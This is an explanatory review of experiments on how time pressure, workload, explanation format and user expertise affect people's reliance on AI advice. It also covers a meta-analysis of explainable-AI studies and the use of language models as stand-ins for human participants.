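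Participants received no AI help, advice before they answered, advice after they answered (with a chance to change their answer), or a random mixture of these from puzzle to puzzle. Under time pressure, they saw two timers. One counted down the time left in the session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then running into negative numbers. Those who saw advice after answering had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. Nothing happened when participants exceeded the recommended time, so the pressure on each puzzle came from a visible timer rather than a strict deadline.

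Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. They predicted that timers would increase overreliance when the advice came first.

#### The first experiment and its carry-over effect

The analysis covered 159 people, who each worked through four five-minute sessions, alternately with and without timers. Standard errors are in brackets.

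| Experiment 1 | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.59 (0.04) | 63 (11) | 41 (5) | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.02) | 48 (4) | 39 (3) | 0.51 (0.05) | 0.56 (0.05) |
| Own answer first | 0.75 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.02) | 65 (4) | 56 (3) | 0.37 (0.04) | 0.42 (0.05) |
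| Mixed | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.65 (0.02) | 61 (4) | 44 (2) | 0.59 (0.06) | 0.65 (0.05) |

When advice came first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56% with timers, but the rise was not significant (*p* = 0.13). People who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike and may explain the result.

This carry-over matters in practice because someone who learns to deal with cases quickly on a busy morning may keep doing so on a quiet afternoon. Swaroop and colleagues did not establish why the carry-over happened, and part of the speed may have come from practice.

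#### The second experiment

To avoid the carry-over, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 316 new participants to a single 20-minute session, either with or without timers.

| Experiment 2 | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.51 (0.03) | 86 (12) | 44 (4) | – | – |
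| Advice first | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.01) | 76 (6) | 41 (2) | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.04) |
| Own answer first | 0.79 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.02) | 79 (5) | 55 (3) | 0.36 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.05) |
| Mixed | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.02) | 76 (5) | 54 (5) | 0.50 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.05) |

This time overreliance rose significantly when advice came first, from 41% to 59% (*p* = 0.008). With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first (*p* = 0.02) and overrelied on the AI more often (*p* = 0.04). Without timers, the groups with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance.

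Accuracy fell by only three points in the advice-first group, although overreliance rose by 18 points. Overreliance was possible on only 40% of the puzzles, and on half of those the AI's answer still earned half a point. Advice also seems to have helped more under time pressure. Compared with people who had no AI, people who got advice first scored 0.11 higher without timers and 0.23 higher with them.

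Some of the rise in overreliance may have had nothing to do with the AI. The measure counts anyone who gives the same answer as the AI, including someone who chooses the second-best medicine on their own. Participants without AI scored much lower with timers, so hurried people probably settled for second-best medicines more often even without its advice. The researchers could have separated this from reliance by checking how often people without AI gave the answer the AI would have recommended.

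It is also less certain that timers affected the advice-first group more than the group that answered first. Overreliance rose by 18 points in the advice-first group and by eight in the other, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors by a rough calculation. The experiment shows that hurried people copied more of the AI's inferior answers when advice came first, but it does not show that answering first protects them from this effect.

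Swaroop and colleagues used the mixed group, who saw advice first on only some puzzles, to test Noti and Chen's finding that people rely on advice more when they see it less often. Without timers, the mixed group overrelied on advice more than people who saw it first on every puzzle (*p* = 0.001). With timers, the difference was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity did not raise it further. But the mixed group's results are hard to interpret, because its overreliance with timers was 65% in the first experiment and 44% in the second.

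Individual habits were more consistent. In both experiments, people who overrelied more than most in the first half tended to do so again in the second. Neither personality nor need for cognition significantly predicted overreliance. If the pattern also holds at work, a system could use people's past behaviour, rather than a questionnaire, to identify who tends to copy its mistakes.

Neither experiment can isolate the effect of the explanation, because it always appeared with the recommendation. The explanation may have helped people find the relevant rule quickly, or it may have led them to accept a medicine they should have compared with others. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results. Their explanation was also unusually easy to verify, so a feature attribution might have a different effect on people in a hurry.

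### Time limits, fines and three kinds of explanation

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the explanation. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people usually do little better than chance. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was correct on half of the 24 reviews, but participants weren't told this.

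One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another saw words highlighted by LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the verdict. A third saw a short text from ChatGPT, which had been told to explain why the review was genuine or fake, whichever the AI had decided. ChatGPT had no information about how the AI had reached its verdict and could have produced a text supporting the opposite one just as readily.

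Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The basic scheme paid $0.50 for each correct answer. The second paid the same but deducted $0.80 for each mistake. The third paid $0.50 only for correct answers given within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen. This third scheme combines a time limit with a financial incentive, unlike the alien experiments, in which missing the recommended time carried no direct penalty.

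The time limit made people given ChatGPT's explanations worse at using the advice. They were less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the advice was right (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong (*p* = 0.009). Both measures also fell for people given LIME's explanations, but not significantly.

In Haduong and Smith's experiment, participants under time pressure followed less of the AI's right advice and more of its wrong advice, so the pressure seems to have made them worse at telling the two apart. Perhaps they had too little time to notice that a fluent explanation was generic, but the experiment did not test this. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported going with its answer when the timer was running. But greater reliance would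 have led people to correct more of their wrong answers, and they corrected fewer.

With the time limit, people averaged about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 under the other schemes, although they could have taken 30 seconds without losing the bonus. A visible clock may therefore make people hurry more than the limit requires.

With deductions, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice than under the basic scheme, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the explanations came from ChatGPT, they also gave up more right answers after wrong advice (*p* = 0.016 after correction). The extra time did not help, presumably because neither the review nor the explanation contained much that could reveal the right answer.

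These results are weak evidence about which explanation is best under pressure. Haduong and Smith write that ChatGPT's text significantly improved accuracy, but a table in their paper lists the same accuracies for all three explanation groups (55% under the basic scheme and 52% with the time limit), so the claim and the table cannot both be correct. The measures of good and bad switching are also coarse, because each person saw about four correct and four incorrect pieces of advice under each scheme, and only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer count.

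### Which step the deadline shortens

A time limit can leave people less time to study a problem before they see the AI's advice, or less time to reconsider their answer afterwards. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. Participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the effect of having less time for this first step depended on the task. They generally tended to keep their first answers, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

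Time pressure at the final step therefore usually reduced reliance, while timers in the alien experiment increased overreliance when advice came first. Hurried people may stay with whatever answer they already have, which would explain both results. If the advice comes first, that answer is the AI's suggestion. People who have already committed to their own answer may not have time to change it.

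The tendency to stay with the answer already available explains at best part of Haduong and Smith's result. Hurried participants corrected fewer of their wrong first answers, which fits this explanation, but they also gave up more of their right ones, which does not. A better test would vary both the order of answer and advice and the time available at each step, and count how often people followed right and wrong advice.

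Extra time may weaken anchoring on an AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted how well students would perform. Those with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation, and those who knew something relevant to a case were more successful at moving away from the AI's suggestion. This makes sense because extra time only lets people use knowledge they already have.

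Haduong and Smith describe the same study's intervention as a delay before the advice appeared. A delay gives people time to form their own opinion, while extra time with the advice on screen lets them doubt it. A designer would have to choose between the two, and evidence that one helps would not show that the other does.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals might cope better with a time limit, since they are used to working quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This percentage affects whether a genetic test on the tissue will be reliable, and pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long.

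Participants first made all 20 estimates alone. At least two weeks later they repeated them with an AI, which showed its own estimate, the cells it had detected, and typical example cells as an explanation. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| Average distance from the true percentage | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
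| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The AI improved the estimates overall (*p* < 0.01). The countdown seems to have reduced accuracy less when the AI was available, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.46).

To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far each person's final estimate was from the AI's estimate and from their own earlier one:

reliance = |final − earlier| / (|final − AI| + |final − earlier|)

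If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and she then changes her estimate to 40%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017). An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports 0.49 and 0.55, but it appears to analyse the same 560 estimates, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports almost identical average confidence with and without time pressure (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5), so the pathologists seem to have relied on the AI more without feeling less sure of their answers.

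The participants had given their own estimates weeks before, so in the second round the AI's estimate was probably the first number they considered. The result fits the idea that hurried people stay with the first answer they consider. But hurried estimates are probably also less consistent, so someone who ignored the AI completely might move further from her earlier estimate under a countdown, and with this measure that could be mistaken for reliance on the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much estimates change by themselves.

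Rosbach and colleagues also counted mistakes that the AI might have caused. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (about 7%), someone who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. This mistake was possible only when the person had been right alone and the AI was wrong, so the share would be higher if it counted only those cases.

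When people made this mistake, their final estimates were 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the size of the errors varied widely. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

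In 29 other cases, the AI led someone from the wrong side of the 25% threshold to the right one. It therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold (38 cases against 29), even though it made estimates more accurate on average. A hospital that uses the estimates to decide whether a test will work would care about the threshold, and a lower average error could hide the harm there.

The countdown also differs somewhat from the pressure pathologists face at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this pressure usually comes from the number of cases. Pathologists can spend more time on a difficult slide and hurry through an easy one, but a fixed ten seconds per image does not allow this.

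### Heavy workloads and brief looks

*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) examines pressure from competing tasks. Thirty people managed simulated drones, with an explainable AI to help on one of several tasks. As the workload increased, they did worse on that task and relied more on the AI, especially if the task had low priority. They also checked fewer of its alerts, although many were false.

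In Alami and colleagues' study of 30 participants, people's use of the explanations changed significantly with the task's priority but not with the workload. This suggests that people consult explanations when they consider a task important, whether or not they are busy. However, a study this small could have missed a moderate effect of workload. If the result holds, hospitals that want busy staff to look at explanations may do better to make clear which cases matter than to add more explanations.

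Even people with no deadline may barely look at an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Most also saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to the suggestion, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text. They could take as long as they liked, but in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this step.

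To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the people who saw it, 87% did not follow it. The researchers first took this as a sign that participants were not trying, but the participants were about as accurate as people who had done the task in a laboratory. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

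The format of the explanation also affected how long people took. Compared with a suggestion alone, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Someone who takes four seconds without an explanation would therefore take about eight seconds with highlights, 13 with the chart and 16 with the text. A ten-second deadline would give her enough time for the highlights but not for the chart or the text, although all three contain the same kind of information. If highlights worked best under that deadline, the result would show that they are quick to read, but not that people understand them better in general.

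People who took less than two seconds for the final answer were right 75.1% of the time, and those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. Participants chose how long to spend and probably spent longest on the hardest cases, so this difference doesn't mean that extra time made their decisions worse. Only an experiment that assigns the time at random can show the effect of extra time.

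The formats that took longest to read were also the most persuasive. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people were more likely to switch to its suggestion if they saw a chart or text than if they saw no explanation. The text gave people without previous experience of AI almost no help in recognising mistakes. They followed 76.7% of the right suggestions and 73.3% of the wrong ones, a difference of 3.4 points. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, a difference of 14.2 points.

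These comparisons are exploratory. The chart and text also came from a later round of the study with a different AI model, so the format was not the only difference between the groups. But the results show that researchers cannot assume people read the explanation, even when there is no deadline. Researchers who want to know whether the explanation helped should at least record how long it was on the screen.

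### When faster acceptance is a gain

Accepting advice quickly saves time but gives up the chance to catch a mistake. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right about a case, *q* the probability that a person is right after a careful review, *L* the cost of an error, and *v* the value of each minute. Accepting at once is better if

*v* × minutes saved > (*q* − *a*) × *L*

Suppose a review takes an officer four minutes longer than accepting the AI's advice, and each minute of her time costs the bank $1. If she is right 90% of the time after a review and the AI is right 80% of the time, reviewing prevents one error in every ten cases, at a cost of $40. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than $40, which is almost certainly true for a loan of several thousand dollars but probably not for deciding which folder an email belongs in. If the AI is right 95% of the time,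 reviewing wastes time and makes the decisions worse.

Whether the officer should accept the AI's advice depends on how accurate it is on the case at hand. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall might be right about 95% of ordinary applicants and 50% of unusual ones. The officer should then accept its advice on the ordinary applicants and review the others. Setting the same deadline for every case prevents this, as does requiring her always to answer first.

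Time can be worth much more when other people are waiting. In the second alien experiment, people with timers took an average of 41 seconds per alien with advice first and 55 seconds when they answered first. In 20 minutes they would treat about 29 aliens and 22 aliens respectively. At the accuracies in the table, advice first would earn 21.7 points and miss 7.6, while answering first would earn 16.6 points and miss 5.2. If each missed point does *c* times as much harm as an earned point does good, the totals are

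advice first: 21.7 − 7.6*c*

own answer first: 16.6 − 5.2*c*

The totals are equal when *c* is about 2.1. The faster method is better if mistakes are less harmful than this, because it treats seven more aliens, and the slower method is better if they are more harmful. This break-even point is rough because the two accuracies, 0.74 and 0.76, may not really differ. If both were 0.75, the faster method would be better until *c* reached 3, the point at which treating another alien does as much harm as good. The calculation also assumes that another alien is always waiting, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who has only ten patients and plenty of time.

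An error in one direction can also do more harm than an error in the other. Rosbach and colleagues explain that overestimating the share of tumour cells can lead a laboratory to run a genetic test on too little tumour material. The test may then miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimates are usually less serious. A pathologist in a hurry might therefore accept an AI's low estimate but take a second look at one just above the threshold.

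Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, proposes choosing explanation interfaces by the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. Her framework is based on earlier research and workshops with designers, not on an experiment. But treating risk and time separately is sensible, because two decisions with the same short deadline can need different help. If the risk is low, the designer can save the user time by showing only the recommendation. If the risk is high, the interface should use the few available seconds to show whatever is most likely to reveal an error, such as a warning that the case is unusual.

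A system could also slow down only some people on some cases. Swaroop and colleagues looked at this in an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure. Among people who tended to overrely on the AI, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first took them longer without making them noticeably more accurate. People who overrelied less gained little from answering first on hard puzzles.

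The researchers knew which puzzles were hard because they had designed them. A bank would have to estimate which applications are hard, perhaps from the AI's uncertainty, and would sometimes be wrong. If the AI were confident but wrong about an unusual applicant, the officer would have too little time for a case that she should review.

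## When a result holds for other people and settings

A bank that wants to explain its loan model will usually have to rely on studies of other people. The participants may have been students or crowd workers, used a different interface, or worked without time pressure. The bank can safely copy a study's choice of explanation if the same one is best for everyone and only the size of its benefit varies, but if the best explanation differs between people, copying that choice could make the bank's decisions worse.

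### Good for whom

The case for naming the user and the setting runs as follows:

1. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps people do something, such as predict the model's output or reject its bad advice.
2. The same explanation can help some people more than others, and it can help the same person more with one display or time limit than with another.
3. A claim that an explanation is good is therefore incomplete until it names the people, the display and the time they had.

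Premise 1 is a choice about how to use the word "good". It fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, which refers to what a human can understand, but someone who only wants an accurate record of how a model works could reject it. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is uneven because many studies that compared displays also changed the explanation's content, and several studies of experts and of people under time pressure had no group without explanations.

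An explanation's quality is still a matter of fact, even though it depends on who uses the explanation and in what setting. The claim "This formula helped American crowd workers with up to an hour to spare predict the model's prices" is true or false regardless of who reads it. The formula might also help estate agents, but the crowd workers' results are not enough to show whether it would.

### A smaller benefit or a different winner

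Suppose researchers test explanations A and B by forward simulation, in which participants use an explanation to predict the model's outputs. Novices predict 70% of outputs correctly with A and 60% with B, while experts predict 75% with A and 85% with B. Which explanation has the higher average then depends on the mix of novices and experts in the study.

| People tested | A | B | Better explanation |
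|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 70% | 60% | A |
| 90% novices, 10% experts | 70.5% | 62.5% | A |
| Half and half | 72.5% | 72.5% | Neither |
| 10% novices, 90% experts | 74.5% | 82.5% | B |
| Experts only | 75% | 85% | B |

A study of mostly novices and a study of mostly experts would recommend different explanations, and both would be right about their own participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, build this dependence into their definition of an explanation's score, which is an average over a stated population:

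score of an explanation = average result over the pairs of a person and an AI system in the population

The result is the outcome the explanation is meant to improve, such as the accuracy of decisions that a person and an AI system make together. The population to which it might generalise includes AI systems as well as people, because an explanation that helps people work with an accurate model may not help them work with a poor one.

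Now suppose that A's scores stay the same but B gets 75% from novices and 90% from experts. B scores 5 points higher than A among novices and 15 points higher among experts, so it also scores higher in any mixture of the two. A bank that tested only novices would choose correctly for its experts but underestimate the benefit to them by 10 points. That error could matter if B took longer to read and the bank had to decide whether the benefit justified the extra time.

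A difference in the size of a benefit may also depend on the unit of measurement. If an explanation raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 80% and experts' from 80% to 90%, novices gain twice as many percentage points, but the explanation halves the errors in both groups. The reversal in the table holds under either measure, since A leads among novices and B among experts whether one counts correct answers or errors.

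In the research described so far, results have sometimes reversed between models or tasks, but rarely between groups of users. Showing people the apartment formula helped them predict a model's output when it had two features and hindered them when it had eight. In the food experiments, most people preferred one explanation in the simplified task and the other in the realistic one. The closest result to a reversal between users is Cau and Spano's tentative finding that people who dislike effortful thinking resisted some wrong advice better with one explanation, and people who enjoy it did so with another. None of these experiments found that one explanation worked better for laypeople and another for professionals doing the same task.

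Part of the reason may be that reversals are hard to establish. Explanation A has to score significantly higher among novices, and explanation B significantly higher among experts. If only the difference among experts is significant, the two explanations might be equally good for novices. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher needs about 125 people, half of them with each explanation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% threshold. A test for a reversal would therefore take about 125 novices and another 125 experts, whereas Cabitza and colleagues' study of ECGs had 19 specialists.

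When a study reports results for novices and experts separately, a bank can recalculate the average for its own mix of staff, as the table does. This assumes that the bank's novices and experts would score like the study's, which is doubtful if the bank also changes the display or the deadline. The study also needs enough people in each group. If 10% of 200 participants are experts, split evenly between two explanations, only ten experts see each one. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the experts' average scores for the two explanations is about nine points, so a 10-point advantage could easily be chance.

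### What does not depend on the reader

Faithfulness is an aspect of quality that does not depend on the user. The letter that gave the applicant's short credit history as the reason was false whoever read it. This does not refute the argument, because premise 1 is about helping people do something. A designer can rule out unfaithful explanations without asking who will read them, but must still choose among the faithful ones. A gain in faithfulness may also make no difference to a particular group of readers, as Baer and colleagues found when they compared heatmaps with 55% and 70% overlap.

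Some effects on people are quite stable. Lage and colleagues found that extra cognitive chunks slowed people down the most in every task and domain, and this may well be true of other people too. A result is more likely to carry over to a new group when it depends on something that group shares with the people studied, such as limited memory, than when it depends on something only one group has, such as knowing what a normal heartbeat looks like.

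User traits can also matter less than expected, as Nimmo and colleagues found with laypeople's age and personality. This suggests that a claim about an explanation need not list every fact about the participants, which would be impossible anyway. Researchers can reasonably leave out a trait such as height, which has no plausible way of affecting the result. They can also leave out a trait if a study large enough to detect a reversal has found none. Neither reason justifies leaving out expertise, display or time.

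### The average effect in 27 articles

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can show how much an effect varies between them. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as an earlier meta-analysis of the same question. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different people worked with and without explanations. The measure is the standardised mean difference:

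effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

| AI advice with explanations, compared with... | Participants | Effect | 95% interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, advice with explanations raises accuracy by about five points over no support. Most of that gain comes from the advice, because adding explanations to the same advice raises accuracy by only about one point.

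Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or from dropping participants after the experiment began. Compared with AI advice alone, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not significant), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies, a significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.02). Excluding the four high-risk studies, out of 33, lowered the average effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no support, where the effect was larger in low-risk studies (0.62 against 0.37).

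I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain. Here it is 50%, so the effect of adding explanations differs between studies, but I² does not measure by how much. A rough calculation that treats all 68 comparisons against AI advice alone as equally precise gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they follow a bell curve centred on 0.09, explanations make decisions worse in about a third of settings.

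The bell curve is a doubtful assumption, because five comparisons account for much of the variation. Without them, I² falls to 15% and the average effect is 0.10. Haag takes this as a sign that the other results are fairly consistent and that the five probably reflect differences in context. But removing the most extreme results makes the rest look more alike in any dataset. Those five comparisons are the best place to start looking for where explanations do the most good or harm.

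#### No significant difference between types

Compared with AI advice alone, the average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). These differences were not significant (*p* = 0.49), and Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance in classification tasks. The intervals are too wide to support such a firm conclusion, since counterfactuals could have a benefit of 0.2, twice the average effect of explanations, or do about as much harm.

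The comparison between types also draws mostly on different studies, with different tasks and participants. When single studies compared types directly, the order sometimes differed from that of the averages. According to Haag's summaries, examples worked better than attributions when people classified images in a study by Nguyen and colleagues, and examples were the most effective type when people identified edible mushrooms in a study by Humer and colleagues. The types are also broad enough that methods within one type can give different results. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people judged whether a change to a piece of furniture would raise its price. Attributions from LIME improved their judgements significantly compared with no support, but attributions from SHAP did not.

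Users and settings can still matter when a study finds no average difference between explanations. In the invented example, a study with equal numbers of novices and experts finds that A and B both score 72.5%. Each group does 10 points better with the opposite explanation, so the differences cancel out in the average.

Haag did not test whether effects differed by user, because too few studies reported participants' AI literacy or trust. The analysis also did not separate participants by time pressure. It excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output, so it provides no evidence about the kind of understanding measured by this task, known as forward simulation. It does establish that a bank cannot expect much from adding an explanation unless it knows more about its own case.

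### Crowd workers in place of professionals

Researchers often test explanations on crowd workers because they are cheaper to recruit than professionals. Crowd workers are a reasonable substitute for loan applicants, who are mostly laypeople, though an applicant cares more about her own loan than a crowd worker does about an invented one. Whether they can substitute for loan officers or doctors depends on whether the same explanation would perform best in both groups.

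Few studies directly compare laypeople with professionals, because few tasks are both possible for laypeople and realistic for professionals. Haag describes a pair of studies by Gombolay and colleagues in which people from the general population and people with a medical background made neurological diagnoses with an AI. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and people with more experience seemed to make worse decisions. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits everyone. But if no explanation reliably helps either group, the studies cannot show that laypeople would pick out the one that helps doctors.

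#### Eight sleep scorers

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested professionals on a task very close to their daily work. An arousal is a brief interruption of sleep, and doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Trained scorers mark where each arousal begins in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing, pulse and other signals. The study's eight scorers each had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics and spent about five and a half hours on the study.

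In some sessions an AI suggested arousals from the start, and in others scorers first worked alone and then used the AI to check their marks. The black-box version of the AI showed only its suggestions, while the transparent version also showed its confidence at each moment, the threshold it used, and which signals had contributed to each suggestion.

Kraft and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 if someone marks every true arousal and nothing else, and falls with misses and false alarms. There was no undisputed list of true arousals, so they used two standards. One was the original clinical annotations, which came from the same source as the AI's training data. The other was a consensus built mainly from the marks the eight participants had made without the AI.

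| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers checking with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI helped scorers when their work was judged against the clinical standard (*p* = 0.012). It made no significant difference when the standard was the consensus (*p* = 0.92), because scorers found more of the arousals but also accepted more false ones. The clinical standard is biased towards an AI that learned from the same clinic, and the consensus is probably biased towards the scorers' unaided marks, which are part of it. The AI clearly moved the scorers towards the clinic's way of scoring, but this made them better at their job only if the clinic was right.

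The study also shows that professionals can differ widely. Working alone on the same two recordings, one scorer marked 48 arousals and another marked 212. If a paper describes its participants only as "experts", another laboratory therefore can't tell whether its own staff are similar.

#### An apparent reversal

The comparison between the transparent AI and the black box looks at first like a reversal caused by the interface.

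| AI help | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Scorers' score divided by AI's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| Transparent from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| Black box as a later check | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Transparent as a later check | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

The scorers' own F1 scores were higher with the black box when help came from the start, and higher with the transparent AI when it was used as a later check. But each row of the table comes from a different patient's recording, and a recording with faint or ambiguous arousals would lower the scores in its row regardless of what the AI displayed. The table therefore cannot show that timing reverses the ranking.

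Kraft and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing the scorers' F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. On this measure, the transparent AI was about 30% better than the black box as a later check. But the ratio also rises when the AI performs poorly. Suppose scorers ignored the AI and got 0.55 on both recordings. Their ratio would be 0.83 where the AI got 0.66 and 0.73 where it got 0.75, so transparency would seem to improve scoring by 14% even though it had no effect. Without the correction, the scorers' F1 was 13% higher with the transparent AI. Showing each recording with the transparent AI to half of the scorers and with the black box to the other half would have removed the problem.

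For diagnosis, the total number of arousals matters more than the exact placement of each mark. Scorers' counts were much closer to the clinical counts when they used the AI as a later check than when they had its suggestions from the start. Transparency made no significant difference. Yet six of the eight scorers said they preferred to have the AI's help from the start. They also rated the transparent AI as more useful than the black box (9.0 against 7.4 out of 10), although scoring with it took about twice as long. Professionals' preferences can therefore be as poor a guide to performance as laypeople's.

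The scorers also could not tell from their professional knowledge whether the explanations were faithful. Under the professional guidelines, an arousal has to be visible in the brain signals, but the chart of the AI's overall reasoning ranked abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing highest. The AI may have relied on these indirect signs, or the explanation method may have misrepresented its reasoning, which Kraft and colleagues acknowledge is possible for some signals. Some scorers noticed that the AI used different data than a human would. They still gave the explanations an average of 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility, and all eight called them completely understandable.

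One of the eight scorers said that the AI marked 95% of arousals correctly. This scorer had the lowest F1 score against the consensus standard, and in one session looked only at the AI's suggestions and finished in five minutes. A researcher might attribute the same behaviour in a crowd worker to low motivation. On that recording, the scorer had the best arousal count of any participant, because the AI's own count happened to be good.

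The eight scorers may also not be typical of their profession. Many experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to give away their knowledge. Those who agreed were probably more favourable to AI than their colleagues, which makes it less surprising that seven of them were willing to use the system as it was or with small changes.

Kraft and colleagues had no lay participants, so their study cannot show whether crowd workers would have reacted differently. Laypeople could not score a night's sleep without long training, and giving them a simpler task would change the work as well as the people. A researcher could separate these effects with three groups: laypeople on a simplified task, professionals on the same simplified task, and professionals on the real one. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of changing the people,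 and comparing the last two would show the effect of changing the task. If the same explanation won in all three groups, crowd workers would be an acceptable substitute for professionals when choosing between those explanations.

### Language models in place of people

Language models are cheaper than crowd workers and don't get tired, so researchers have begun to test whether the models can stand in for human participants. Kenny and colleagues adapted five published human studies for 14 models that can read text and images. They expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to give them the same scores.

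A language model can rank explanations in the same order as people's scores do even when its own scores are wrong, because its errors can cancel out. In one study, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and then got 63.6% of test questions right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% without explanations. A model that scored 10 points too high in every condition would still produce the right order. If it scored 10 points too high with causal explanations but only 7 points too high with counterfactual ones, it would get 71.4% and 70.6%, and the order would be wrong. The order stays right as long as the model's errors for two explanations differ by less than people's scores do. When people's scores are only two points apart, a small difference in the errors can reverse the order.

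Agreement between language models and people varied across the five studies. In one, six explanations affected how willing people were to watch what a system recommended, and GPT-5's average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90. In another, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a prediction model by editing its training data. They did best with a display that combined information about the data with explanations of the model, next best with only the information about the data, and worst with only the explanations. Twelve of the 14 language models correlated positively with this order, but only five had a 95% interval entirely above zero.

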